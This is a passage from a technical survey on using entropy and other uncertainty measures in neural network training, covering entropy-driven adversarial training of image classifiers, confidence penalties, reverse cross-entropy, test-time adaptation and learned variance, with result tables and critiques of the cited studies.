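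Which method is more robust also depends on the type of limit placed on changes to the image. On pictures of clothing, Pagliardini and colleagues tested one limit on each pixel and another on the total size of the change, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. With a limit of 0.2 per pixel, robust accuracy was 58.3% for loss-driven training and 49.6% for training only on images with raised entropy. With a total limit of 1.5, it was 2.8% for loss-driven training and 27.5% for entropy training. Neither method was clearly more robust overall. The entropy search had a training limit of 0.5, large enough to turn any image into uniform grey, while the loss-driven networks did best with a training limit of 0.2.

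### Settings and the trade-off with ordinary accuracy

For each method, Pagliardini and colleagues tried training limits from 0.01 to 0.08 with various step sizes and numbers of steps, and reported the setting with the highest robust accuracy averaged over the two test limits. By this average, the altered-images-only version led by about 2 points on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, tied with loss-driven training on house numbers, and trailed by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 with augmentation.

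Choosing settings using the same scores that a study reports tends to make every method look slightly better than it is. In the comparison with augmentation, the version that used only altered images did best at 0.08, the largest limit tested, so a larger one might have worked better.

Entropy-driven training has a clearer advantage in ordinary accuracy. With augmentation, the version trained only on altered images classified 87.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 83.8% for loss-driven training. The version that also trained on unaltered images reached 83.4%, so including such images does not by itself explain the gain. Pagliardini and colleagues also found that entropy-driven training had higher ordinary accuracy across the training limits they tried. However, comparing the methods at equal limits favours entropy-driven training, because its search usually makes a less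 damaging change than PGD does.

They compare the trade-off by averaging ordinary and robust accuracy. Without augmentation, the best averages at 0.03 were 55.7% for the altered-images-only version and 52.6% for PGD on CIFAR-10, and 66.7% and 64.6% on house numbers. For the networks with augmentation, averaging the published accuracies puts PGD ahead at 0.03, with 65.7% to 62.3%, and the altered-images-only version ahead at 0.01, with 82.2% to 78.4%. These networks used settings chosen for robust accuracy, so both methods might reach higher averages with other settings.

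An average also gives ordinary and robust accuracy equal weight. Ordinary accuracy might matter more to someone who expects few attacks, and robust accuracy to someone who filters hostile uploads. With augmentation, switching from PGD to the altered-images-only version raises accuracy by 3.7 points on unaltered images and lowers it by 10.5 points against attacks of strength 0.03. If all inputs were of these two kinds, the switch would raise overall accuracy when fewer than about 26% were attacks.

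The experiments don't establish that entropy itself is responsible for the benefits. Pagliardini and colleagues say their method is most similar to an earlier one that increases the loss but stops early to limit how far the image goes past the boundary. They compare their method with PGD and with TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output around an image, but not with that earlier method. Stopping near the boundary might be enough, whichever quantity the search increases.

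### Small training sets and transferred features

Entropy-driven training also did well in two tests of ordinary accuracy. In the first, Pagliardini and colleagues trained on only 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and altered the network's internal features instead of the pixels. Accuracy was 48.2% with ordinary training, 37.3% when the features were altered to increase the loss, and 52.5% or 53.1%, depending on the version, when they were altered to increase the entropy. The gain of 4 to 5 points over ordinary training suggests that the method can help when labelled images are scarce, although the test had no simpler controls, such as random changes to the features.

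In the second test, they took networks trained on CIFAR-10, froze their internal features and trained a new classifier on those features for CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 42.5% with features from ordinary training, 42.6% with PGD and 45.3% with the altered-images-only version. They interpret the last result as a sign of less simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to rely on the simplest features that separate the training classes. The evidence is indirect, because features can transfer better for other reasons.

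In a third test, Pagliardini and colleagues trained wider and wider networks on the clothing pictures and found that entropy-driven training could exceed the accuracy of ordinary training on unaltered images. But the ordinary network had the original width, so the extra width may explain the gain.

### What happens with several members

Pagliardini and colleagues motivate their method partly by epistemic uncertainty, which they say should be the target when training with perturbations. But their main experiments use one network with one prediction per image, to make the comparison with PGD fair. Mean variance and mutual information are then zero for every image, so they provide no gradient for the search. The search instead maximizes the entropy of a single prediction, which can be high because an image is ambiguous. The results therefore support training on images near the decision boundary,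 but they don't show whether disagreement between ensemble members is useful for choosing training inputs.

Ledda and colleagues left attacks on epistemic uncertainty to later work. Manunza tried increasing disagreement directly by altering MNIST images to raise an epistemic score based on the covariance of the member predictions. He used either a small Bayesian network or a dropout network. Each step averaged over ten predictions, so the search needed about ten times as many forward passes as PGD. Both networks became fairly robust to ten-step PGD, and the results looked much like those from raising predictive entropy. He published the results only as curves for small networks, which aren't enough to detect a modest difference between the two scores.

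He then continued with entropy alone, partly because it needs no labels and partly because earlier work had used entropy to regularise networks. Disagreement needs no labels either, so the first reason does not favour entropy over it.

His later CIFAR-10 experiments combined five dropout passes, but they searched for inputs that raised the predictive entropy, which reflects both disagreement between the passes and ambiguity in the input. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs, with a limit of 8 brightness levels. The last two attacks used 50 steps and ten random starting points.

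| Training method | Unaltered | One-step attack | PGD | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, ten steps | 82% | 54% | 49% | 76% |
| Entropy, ten steps, five passes | 88% | 50% | 46% | 60% |
| Loss, one step | 84% | 91% | 0% | 2% |

The two ten-step methods had similar accuracy under PGD, given an uncertainty of about 6 points on each figure. The network trained on entropy was clearly less accurate under the entropy attack, although it had been trained on that kind of change. Manunza attributes this to the weaker changes used in its training, since a search that tends to stop near the boundary often changes the input by less than the limit allows.

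The last row shows catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained on a one-step attack withstands that attack but has no protection against stronger ones. This problem matters because one-step training takes much less computation than ten-step training. When Manunza trained with a single entropy step and one pass, accuracy under PGD also fell eventually, but later and less sharply. Pagliardini and colleagues report a similar result on the clothing pictures.

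If an uncertainty score also rises on unfamiliar inputs, increasing it might move images away from the training data instead of towards the decision boundary. Pagliardini and colleagues saw both movements in a two-dimensional example where the network's last layer was a Gaussian process, a design meant to express uncertainty far from the data. When Manunza used such a network on CIFAR-10, PGD training was slightly more robust than entropy-driven training, which had sudden, brief drops in accuracy. He suspected that a constraint on the network's weights caused the drops, and training was more stable without it. The 2022 paper, as revised on 28 February that year, still lists other ways to estimate uncertainty as future work.

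### Selecting whole examples before perturbing them

Uncertainty can also be used to choose which examples to perturb, with the perturbations themselves still designed to increase the loss. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Yang, Peracchio and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from a large US children's hospital. The network predicts whether the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, ejects too little of its blood with each beat. The main threshold was an ejection fraction of 40% or less.

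At each training iteration, they computed the entropy of the network's prediction for every training ECG and selected the 30% with the highest entropy. They then altered these recordings to raise the loss. The selection changes during training as the network's weights change. Ranking takes only one forward pass per recording, and it avoids running the 20-step search for alterations on the other 70%.

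Selecting uncertain recordings can leave altered recordings with the wrong label, because a recording close to the boundary between classes needs only a small change to resemble the other class. The entropy search is meant to reduce this risk. Yang and colleagues tried to keep the altered ECGs realistic by using an autoencoder to compress each recording, changing the compressed code, and decoding the result, instead of changing the signal directly.

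They also included a term meant to keep the altered signal similar to the original, but the published formula has the opposite effect. It maximises the loss minus the similarity, which favours less similar signals. The term has a weight of only 0.1, so it may have mattered little.

The full training set had 124,265 ECGs from 49,158 patients, and the test set had 54,230 from 21,068 patients. To imitate a smaller hospital, Yang and colleagues trained on a random 10% of the training ECGs, which would contain about 340 with an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Ordinary training gave an AUROC for this outcome of 0.94 when it used the full training set and 0.88 when it used the subset. When their method used the subset, its AUROC was within 0.03 of that from ordinary training on the full set for every threshold they tested. When it used the full set, its results were similar to those of ordinary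 training or slightly better.

They tested the effect of selection on the 1,145 test ECGs from patients with pacemakers. These recordings are harder to interpret because the pacemaker's signals can hide the heart's own rhythm. All the networks in the table trained on the 10% subset.

| AUROC for pacemaker patients | Ejection fraction ≤ 50% | ≤ 40% | ≤ 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
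| Full method | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Without selection by entropy | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Without the autoencoder | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Selecting uncertain recordings raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04. Adversarial training without selection raised it by 0.05 to 0.07 over ordinary training, so most of the improvement did not depend on selection. The intervals for the full method and the version without selection overlap at the 50% and 30% thresholds and touch at 40%. They come from resampling the test ECGs, so they don't include the variation from retraining or drawing a different 10% subset.

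Selection might also help for a reason unrelated to the boundary. Only 2.7% of the training ECGs had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. If all of these were among the most uncertain 30%, their share of the selected recordings would rise to about 9%. Giving a rare class a larger share of the training data can by itself improve a network's predictions. A comparison with a random 30% that had the same mix of healthy and ill patients would separate this effect from the effect of uncertainty, but the study doesn't include one.

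It is also unclear how much data a small hospital would need, because Yang and colleagues do not say how many ECGs they used to train the autoencoder. If it learned from the whole collection, even without labels, the 10% condition relied on data that a small hospital might not have. The test patients also came from the same hospital as the training patients.

Yang and colleagues use "robustness" to mean good predictions from little training data and for unusual groups of patients. They report AUROC on ordinary ECGs and don't test the network under attack, so the study gives no evidence that choosing uncertain examples improves robust accuracy.

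## Changing the model's certainty through the loss

Entropy-driven perturbations affect a network's certainty only indirectly, by altering the images it learns from. A loss can act on certainty directly by rewarding or penalising a score such as entropy during training. Most methods for adversarial robustness are meant to make networks less certain, while methods for adapting to unlabelled data are meant to make them more certain.

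### Subtracting entropy from the loss

Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, train with the ordinary cross-entropy minus a multiple of the output's entropy:

$$-\log p_y-\lambda H(p)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the entropy term. They call this entropy maximisation and use $\lambda=2$ in most experiments.

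With a positive $\lambda$, the loss no longer keeps falling as $p_y$ approaches 1 but has a minimum at a lower probability. The wrong classes share the remaining probability equally there, and setting the derivative to zero gives a condition on the probability $q$ of the correct class:

$$\lambda\log\frac{(C-1)\,q}{1-q}=\frac{1}{q}$$

For ten classes and $\lambda=2$, the solution gives the correct class a probability of about 0.33 and each wrong class 0.074. The correct class still has the highest probability, so this low confidence need not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 classified 94.7% of unaltered test images correctly with the entropy term and 94.8% without it. The low confidence does worsen calibration, since a network that is right 95% of the time with a confidence of 0.33 has a calibration error of about 0.6.

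Label smoothing has almost the same effect. It mixes the label with an even split over the classes, and when the even split has a weight of 0.74, the targets are again 0.33 and 0.074. The methods differ mainly for extreme outputs. Label smoothing's penalty grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero, whereas the entropy term can change the loss by at most $\lambda\log C$. Jin and colleagues tested both and got similar results.

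### Weak attacks, strong attacks and adapted attacks

Some networks were trained with the entropy term alone, and others with adversarial training plus the entropy term on both the unaltered and the altered images. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The limits are in brightness levels, and adversarial training used a limit of 8. The CW attack is PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which uses the logits instead of the probabilities.

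| Attack | Ordinary training | Entropy term alone | Adversarial training | TRADES | Adversarial training with entropy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 94.7% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 87.9% |
| PGD, 10 steps, limit 8 | 0% | 37.5% | 48.9% | 51.4% | 53.9% |
| PGD, 40 steps, limit 8 | 0% | 5.0% | 43.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| CW, 40 steps, limit 8 | 0% | 6.7% | 43.6% | 45.8% | 44.5% |
| PGD, 40 steps, limit 16 | 0% | 0.7% | 10.3% | 15.3% | 19.6% |
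| CW, 40 steps, limit 16 | 0% | 1.2% | 10.7% | 14.5% | 17.8% |

The entropy term alone gave almost no protection. Accuracy was 37.5% under ten steps of PGD and fell to 5.0% under forty. Each step was a tenth of the perturbation limit, so ten steps could reach the limit only if they all went in the same direction.

The entropy term had made the gradients misleading, a problem called gradient obfuscation. An attacker who can see the network should do at least as well as one who can't, but a ten-step attack computed on the network itself left 37.5% of images correctly classified, while the same attack computed on a separate, ordinarily trained network left only 13.3%. In a further test on 1,000 images, a PGD attack failed on 368, but trying 10,000 random changes per image produced adversarial examples for 20 of those. The same search found none for the network trained with both the entropy term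 and adversarial training.

Jin and colleagues also designed an attack specifically against that combined network. Because the network had learned to produce soft outputs, they used smoothed labels in the attack's loss and chose the best amount of smoothing for each attack. At a limit of 8, robust accuracy was 45.05%, slightly below the 45.21% for TRADES. Adversarial training without the entropy term had 43.0% under the weaker 40-step attack, so the combined network is probably still about 2 points better than adversarial training alone. At a limit of 16, it beat plain adversarial training by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 4 on CIFAR-100.

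The entropy term helped most against changes twice as large as those in training, where accuracy was low for every method. It barely changed the accuracy of TRADES, which fell from 46.7% to 46.4% under a 40-step attack with a limit of 8. On a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, it raised the accuracy of adversarial training from 45.5% to 53.0% under PGD but only from 46.2% to 50.4% under the CW attack, so part of the gain under PGD depended on the attack's loss. None of these tests used AutoAttack.

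Jin and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller gradients. They measured the norm of the Jacobian matrix, which is the fastest rate at which the logits can change as the image changes. Adding the entropy term to adversarial training reduced this norm from 10.69 to 0.84, a factor of about 13. But the average gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit also fell, from 6.12 to 1.12. Dividing every logit by 5.5 would have shrunk both numbers equally without changing any predicted label. Only the remaining factor of about 2.3 could reflect a gain in stability.

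Dividing each image's lead by its Jacobian norm removes the effect of scale, but the ratio by itself is still a poor guide to robustness. It averaged 2.81 for the network trained with the entropy term alone and 2.99 for the one that also had adversarial training, yet their accuracies under an attack that limited the total size of the change were 16.6% and 61.4%. The Jacobian describes the logits only very close to the image, and without adversarial training the logits curved sharply a short distance away.

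### Reverse cross-entropy

*Robust Deep Learning via Reverse Cross-Entropy Training and Thresholding Test* (Pang, Du and Zhu, 2017) describes an earlier method that keeps the network certain of the correct class and spreads out only the probabilities of the wrong ones. The aim is to give the network's normal predictions a recognisable pattern, so that software can refuse inputs whose predictions don't fit it.

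They considered adding a term to the cross-entropy that favours equal wrong classes, but found that this biases the output. With weight $\lambda$ on that term, the best probability for the correct class is $1/(1+\lambda)$ instead of 1. They therefore train the network to give the wrong answer. The reverse label assigns 0 to the correct class and $1/(C-1)$ to each of the others, and the loss is the cross-entropy with this label:

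$$-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne y}\log p_j$$

The result is what Pang and colleagues call a "liar" classifier, which gives the correct class the lowest probability. Reversing the sign of every logit at test time turns it into an ordinary classifier. Suppose the trained network's logits are −5 for the correct class and 0 for each of the nine wrong classes. The correct class then has a probability of 0.0007. With the signs reversed, its logit is 5 and its probability is 0.943, while each wrong class has a probability of 0.006.

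Pang and colleagues prove that this works whenever the reversed task is learned well. If no output differs from the reverse label by more than a small $\alpha$, the sign-reversed output differs from the true label by at most $\alpha(C-1)^2$, and its values for any two wrong classes differ by at most $2\alpha^2(C-1)^2$. A 32-layer ResNet trained this way correctly classified 92.1% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 92.2% after ordinary training.

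To detect attacks, the software rescales the probabilities below the top one so that they sum to one, and computes their entropy. For ten classes, the maximum is $\log 9$, or 2.20 nats. Suppose an attack on an image of a 1 stops just after the network changes its answer, at 0.51 for "7", 0.47 for "1" and 0.0025 for each other digit. Most of the remaining probability is on "1", so the entropy is only 0.26 nats. The software multiplies the network's confidence by a factor that decreases as the entropy falls below its maximum, and gives no answer if the product is below a threshold.

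The experiments used only the one-step fast gradient sign method, which was not designed to evade the refusal rule. Pang and colleagues expected the method to work against other attacks because their geometric argument is general. But an attacker who knows the rule can search for an image that gives a wrong class the highest probability and the other classes equal probabilities, much as Carlini and Wagner did against dropout variance.

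### Robust accuracy that falls late in training

Jin and colleagues trained every network to the last scheduled epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training set). The stopping point matters because robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), it was more severe with larger training limits and mild at a limit of 2.

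The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the best epoch. According to *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), the usual remedies for overfitting, such as explicit regularisation and data augmentation, do not improve on it.

*Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) suggests that overconfidence on the altered training images is a possible cause of robust overfitting. The paper compares networks from the best and the last epoch of one training run. The last network assigned the altered training images mostly to their correct classes, while the best one spread them more widely across classes. This is compatible with the underconfidence that Ledda and colleagues found in most adversarially trained networks, because they measured it on unaltered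 test images.

The comparison is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it may seem, because it is based on predicted labels, not probabilities. A concentration on the correct class means only that the network classified more of its attacked training images correctly, which is already part of the definition of robust overfitting.

For a measure that a training algorithm can lower, Zhang and colleagues turn to the logits. They attack each of $n$ training images, compute the variance of the resulting logits across the classes, and average over the images:

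$$\mathrm{AC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}(z_{ij}-\bar{z}_i)^2$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the logit for class $j$ on the attacked version of image $i$, and $\bar{z}_i$ is the average of that image's logits. They call this quantity adversarial certainty. It is a form of logit variance, so it is high when the network is certain.

### Two updates in each iteration

Their method changes the weights twice in each training iteration. It first attacks a batch of images using the current weights $\theta_t$ and moves the weights in the direction that lowers adversarial certainty:

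$$\theta_{t+0.5}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{AC}(\theta_t)$$

It then attacks the images again using the new weights and makes an ordinary adversarial training update, which lowers the loss $L_{\mathrm{rob}}$ on the attacked images:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_{t+0.5}-\gamma\,\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta_{t+0.5})$$

The step sizes $\eta$ and $\gamma$ control the two updates. The first update makes the network less certain, and the second trains it to classify the attacks that now work against it. Because the method runs two attacks, an epoch took 143 seconds, compared with 80 seconds for a version that runs one attack and adds adversarial certainty to the loss as a penalty.

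Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, using a limit of 8 and training for 200 epochs. They added it to standard adversarial training, to TRADES and to MART, a variant that emphasises misclassified images. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, without and then with the certainty step.

| Network | Training method | Last epoch | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial training | 39.66% → 42.78% | 45.71% → 48.20% |
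| PreActResNet-18 | TRADES | 44.99% → 46.40% | 48.06% → 48.96% |
| PreActResNet-18 | MART | 44.68% → 47.24% | 46.01% → 47.69% |
| WideResNet-34 | Adversarial training | 45.84% → 49.75% | 51.94% → 53.33% |
| WideResNet-34 | TRADES | 47.74% → 51.80% | 52.63% → 53.99% |
| WideResNet-34 | MART | 44.89% → 47.65% | 50.31% → 51.48% |

The certainty step raised robust accuracy in all twelve comparisons. It usually also raised accuracy on unaltered images, with exceptions at the best epoch of the larger network, where MART's fell from 83.3% to 80.1%.

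The certainty step reduced robust overfitting only modestly for the smaller network, PreActResNet-18. With standard adversarial training, its robust accuracy fell 6.1 points between the best and last epochs without the step and 5.4 points with it. The last epoch with the step reached 42.78%, still below the baseline's best epoch at 45.71%, so early stopping alone helped more than the certainty step alone. Combining the two worked best. For WideResNet-34, the step reduced the drop from 6.1 to 3.6 points.

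The timing of the benefit also suggests that the step does more than prevent a late decline. When Zhang and colleagues introduced it only at epoch 101, after the first cut in the learning rate, robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 45.8% at the last epoch and 50.5% at the best epoch. Using it from the start gave a similar 45.6% at the last epoch but a higher 52.2% at the best.

### Other measures and larger steps

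They also tried lowering the network's confidence or raising its entropy instead of lowering the logit variance. The results are for PreActResNet-18 under 20 steps of PGD.

| Measure in the first update | Last epoch | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None (adversarial training only) | 41.51% | 49.23% |
| Entropy | 44.27% | 51.00% |
| Confidence | 44.40% | 51.14% |
| Logit variance | 45.55% | 52.20% |

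Logit variance did best, but at the last epoch the other two measures achieved about 70% of its 4-point gain, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on using variance. The difference of just over a point could come from the step size, because the measures have different scales and each needs its own setting.

Lowering certainty further did not always improve robust accuracy. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues took the network from the last epoch of ordinary adversarial training and trained it for one more epoch with certainty steps between 0.1 and 2.0. Adversarial certainty fell steadily as the step grew, but robust accuracy rose only up to a step of about 1.3 and then declined. When they started from the best epoch instead, the gains were smaller and robust accuracy did not decline for steps up to 2.0.

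They attribute the decline to a large step moving the weights out of a feasible region, within which lower certainty does improve robustness. But they have no independent way to identify this region, so its boundary is wherever the improvement stops, which makes the claim hard to refute. The advice to choose the step size carefully for a network that has already overfitted is still useful.

### Halving the logits

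Low adversarial certainty cannot by itself make a network robust. For example, dividing every logit by two reduces the variance to a quarter of its original value. For logits of 5, 3 and 1, the variance falls from 2.67 to 0.67, and the top probability falls from 0.867 to 0.665. But the largest logit remains the largest for every image, altered or not, so the same images withstand the worst permitted change. The same objection applies to entropy and confidence, which also change when the logits shrink.

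Measured robust accuracy can still change, because an attack follows the gradient of the loss, and smaller logits change that gradient. The house-number results of Zhang and colleagues suggest this effect. For WideResNet-34 at the last epoch, the certainty step raised accuracy from 46.8% to 60.4% under 20 steps of PGD, but only from 41.7% to 42.3% under AutoAttack. Most of the gain under PGD was therefore resistance to that particular attack. The CIFAR-10 gain for PreActResNet-18 was much more consistent, at 4.0 points under PGD and 3.1 under AutoAttack.

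The CIFAR-10 gains are good evidence that the two-step procedure produces more robust networks, but they don't establish that lower certainty is the reason, because the procedure also changes which attacks the network trains on and the weights at which the second gradient is computed. To help separate these effects, the study would have needed a control that only rescaled the logits before each attack, or one that moved the weights by the same distance in another direction, but it includes neither.

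Smaller logits could still matter during training. If the class with logit 5 is correct, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to that logit is −0.133. Halving the logits changes it to −0.335, about 2.5 times as large in magnitude. Keeping the logits small might therefore stop correctly classified images from losing their influence on later updates. If so, the benefit would come from those updates, and shrinking the logits of a finished network would not produce it.

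The version with a simple penalty is a partial test of whether lower variance is enough. On PreActResNet-18 it nearly matched the two-step method, with AutoAttack accuracy of 42.4% at the last epoch and 47.0% at the best. On WideResNet-34 it did worse than plain adversarial training, with 44.2% compared with 45.8% at the last epoch and 45.0% compared with 51.9% at the best. A badly chosen penalty weight could explain this, but the result shows that penalising certainty does not reliably help.

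Zhang and colleagues also prove a theorem about a linear classifier with two classes, but it doesn't answer the objection about scale. In the proof, certainty is no longer the variance of the logits. It is

$$\frac{2R^2-2R+1}{8}$$

where $R$ is the classifier's accuracy on altered training examples. Multiplying all the classifier's weights by a positive constant would leave $R$ unchanged, and therefore this certainty too. Within a certain range, the theorem shows that one training step on more strongly altered examples, which the classifier gets wrong more often, leads to better robustness. That is a result about the strength of training examples, and it applies to deep networks only by analogy.

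### Evidence from other training methods

Methods designed for other reasons can also lower adversarial certainty. Zhang and colleagues found that two such methods lowered it and improved robust accuracy: adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to withstand harmful changes to its weights, and a method that encourages consistent predictions on augmented images. Adding the certainty step to these methods raised AutoAttack accuracy in all twelve comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.9 points.

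Weight perturbation alone reached 48.75% at the last epoch for PreActResNet-18, compared with 48.20% for the certainty step at its best. Low certainty may therefore accompany good robust training without causing it. The certainty step also moves the weights before computing the second update, so it may work partly by the same mechanism as weight perturbation.

A similar association appears in distillation, where a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that teachers with lower entropy on attacked images had students with more severe robust overfitting. This is again a correlation, because those teachers may differ from the others in more than their certainty.

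A method that pushes in the opposite direction makes the overconfidence explanation less convincing. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, measure how far the other probabilities lie from that of the correct class:

$$M=\sqrt{\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j=1}^{C}(p_j-p_y)^2}$$

One method adds a term to the adversarial training loss that raises $M$ on attacked images, making the network more certain of the correct class. The term applies only to attacked images that the network already classifies correctly, because a larger $M$ on a misclassified image could mean an even lower probability for the correct class.

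Fakorede and colleagues report better robust accuracy under AutoAttack for both standard adversarial training and TRADES. They also note that critics have attributed the gains from earlier logit-shrinking methods to gradient obfuscation. Zhang and colleagues lower the variance of logits on all attacked images, while Fakorede and colleagues raise the spread of probabilities on some of them, so the two approaches are not exact opposites. But if both improve robustness, the overall level of certainty can't fully explain the improvement.

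### Lowering entropy on unlabelled data

Entropy can substitute for a supervised loss when a classifier must adapt to new conditions without labels. In *Tent* (2020), Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues proposed adapting a trained network during testing by minimising the entropy of its predictions. They observed that predictions with lower entropy were more often correct on corrupted images, and that entropy rose with the severity of the corruption.

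Minimising entropy on a single image has a trivial solution: giving all the probability to the class that is already most probable. Tent therefore adapts on a batch of images at a time and changes only a small set of shared parameters. In each normalisation layer, it recalculates the mean and variance of the features from the new images. It then uses gradient descent on the entropy to adjust a scale and a shift for each feature channel. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.

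The table gives error rates, so lower is better. The corrupted CIFAR results are averages over 15 kinds of corruption at the highest severity.

| New images | No adaptation | New mean and variance only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 40.8% | 17.3% | 14.3% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-100 | 67.2% | 42.6% | 37.3% |
| MNIST digits, after training on house numbers | 18.2% | 15.7% | 10.0% |

On corrupted CIFAR-10, recalculating the mean and variance accounted for 23.5 of the 26.5 points of improvement, and minimising entropy added the other 3. On corrupted ImageNet, the entropy step had a larger effect, reducing the error rate from 49.9% to 44.0%. Rescaling the logits doesn't change the predicted labels, so the gains must come from how the adjusted scales and shifts change the features inside the network.

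Minimising entropy strengthens whatever the network already tends to predict, so it depends on most of those predictions being right. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on house numbers, it misclassified 71.3% of the images before adaptation and 79.8% after adaptation with Tent. Sharing parameters across a batch also doesn't prevent the network from assigning every image to the same class with complete confidence, which gives an entropy of zero.

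Later methods try to limit this damage. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes how errors can accumulate as adaptation continues, and cites evidence that adapting on high-entropy images can make a network worse. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) covers methods that update only on low-entropy images or look for weights that can shift slightly without changing the entropy much. It also lists a few methods that raise entropy for specific purposes, including one that raises it on images of unknown classes.

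### Entropy as a reward for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a softmax distribution over its vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding low entropy requires no answer key, but according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this reward is informative only if the model already gives a useful amount of probability to good solutions and its confidence is correlated with correctness on the task.

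According to the same survey, the method is sensitive to the model's initial entropy, and continued training can lead to overconfidence and worse reasoning. The problem can also arise when the reward does check answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examines training with verifiable rewards, during which entropy can fall very low. Larger drops in entropy were associated with worse calibration. Performance could keep improving without a loss of entropy, and the relationship between performance and entropy varied greatly from task to task.

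*ERR+* (2026) rewards falling entropy because entropy dropped more often and by larger amounts in correct reasoning than in incorrect reasoning. It gives the reward only when the answer is correct, since a model could otherwise learn to produce such drops in plausible but wrong answers.

*Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) changes how strongly training responds to individual choices within an answer. Its experiments on mathematical problems linked repeated failures to low entropy, where the model was confident in a wrong conclusion, while failures with higher entropy left more alternatives open. The paper therefore proposes concentrating penalties on the low-entropy choices in wrong answers and giving more reward to the high-entropy choices in correct ones.

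## Training a network to report its own uncertainty

A penalty on entropy or logit variance pushes certainty in the same direction on every input. Other training methods try to teach a network which inputs it should be uncertain about, often so that a single forward pass gives both a prediction and a usable uncertainty score. Training data contain labels but don't specify how uncertain the network should be, so each method has to infer this from something else, such as the size of the network's errors or the disagreement between random passes.

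### Predicting a mean and a variance

The oldest version is for regression, where the label is a number. Nix and Weigend (1994) gave a network two outputs for each input, a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and trained both with the Gaussian loss

$$\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $y$ is the label. The first term penalises a large variance. The second penalises errors, but less so when the variance is large. For a given error, the loss is smallest when the variance equals the squared error. Over many similar inputs, the variance output therefore tends towards the average squared error, although nobody has labelled the noise.

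The same mechanism can stop the network from learning hard cases. Suppose it predicts 5 and the label is 7, an error of 2. With a variance of 1 the loss is 2, and raising the variance to 4 lowers it to 1.19. But this also reduces the size of the gradient on the mean, $|\mu-y|/\sigma^2$, from 2 to 0.5, so the example has a quarter of its former influence on the prediction. An easy example with an error of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01 has a gradient of 10. If the first example was hard but not noisy, the network may never learn it, because raising the variance lowered the loss faster than correcting the prediction would have.

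One fix is to train the mean alone with squared error and add the variance afterwards. Seitzer and colleagues (2022) instead multiply each example's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, treating this factor as a constant when computing gradients. In the example with a variance of 4, $\beta=0.5$ doubles the gradient on the mean to 1, and $\beta=1$ restores it to 2, as with squared error. The factor doesn't change which variance is best for a given error, but it gives truly noisy labels more influence on the mean, an influence that the original loss usefully limited.

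Neither repair helps if the network memorises its training labels. Its training errors then approach zero, and so does the learned variance, however large its errors on new inputs are.

### Learned noise on the logits

Class labels have no numerical error to square, so Kendall and Gal (2017) moved the noise to the logits. Their network outputs a logit and a noise level for each class. It adds Gaussian noise of that size to the logits $T$ times, applies the softmax each time, and computes the cross-entropy of the averaged probabilities:

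$$-\log\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{softmax}(z+\sigma\odot\epsilon_t)_y$$

Here $z$ is the vector of logits, $\sigma$ is the vector of noise levels, $\epsilon_t$ is a fresh draw of standard normal noise for each class, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. Each draw takes little compute because only the softmax has to run again.

A two-class example shows why the network would learn to add noise. Suppose the predicted class's logit leads by 4, and noise raises or lowers that lead by 4 with equal probability. If the prediction is wrong, noise raises the correct class's average probability from 0.018 to 0.25, so the loss falls from 4.02 to 1.39. If the prediction is right, noise lowers that probability from 0.98 to 0.75, and the loss rises from 0.02 to 0.29. Noise therefore lowers the average loss on types of input that the network misclassifies more than about 9% of the time.

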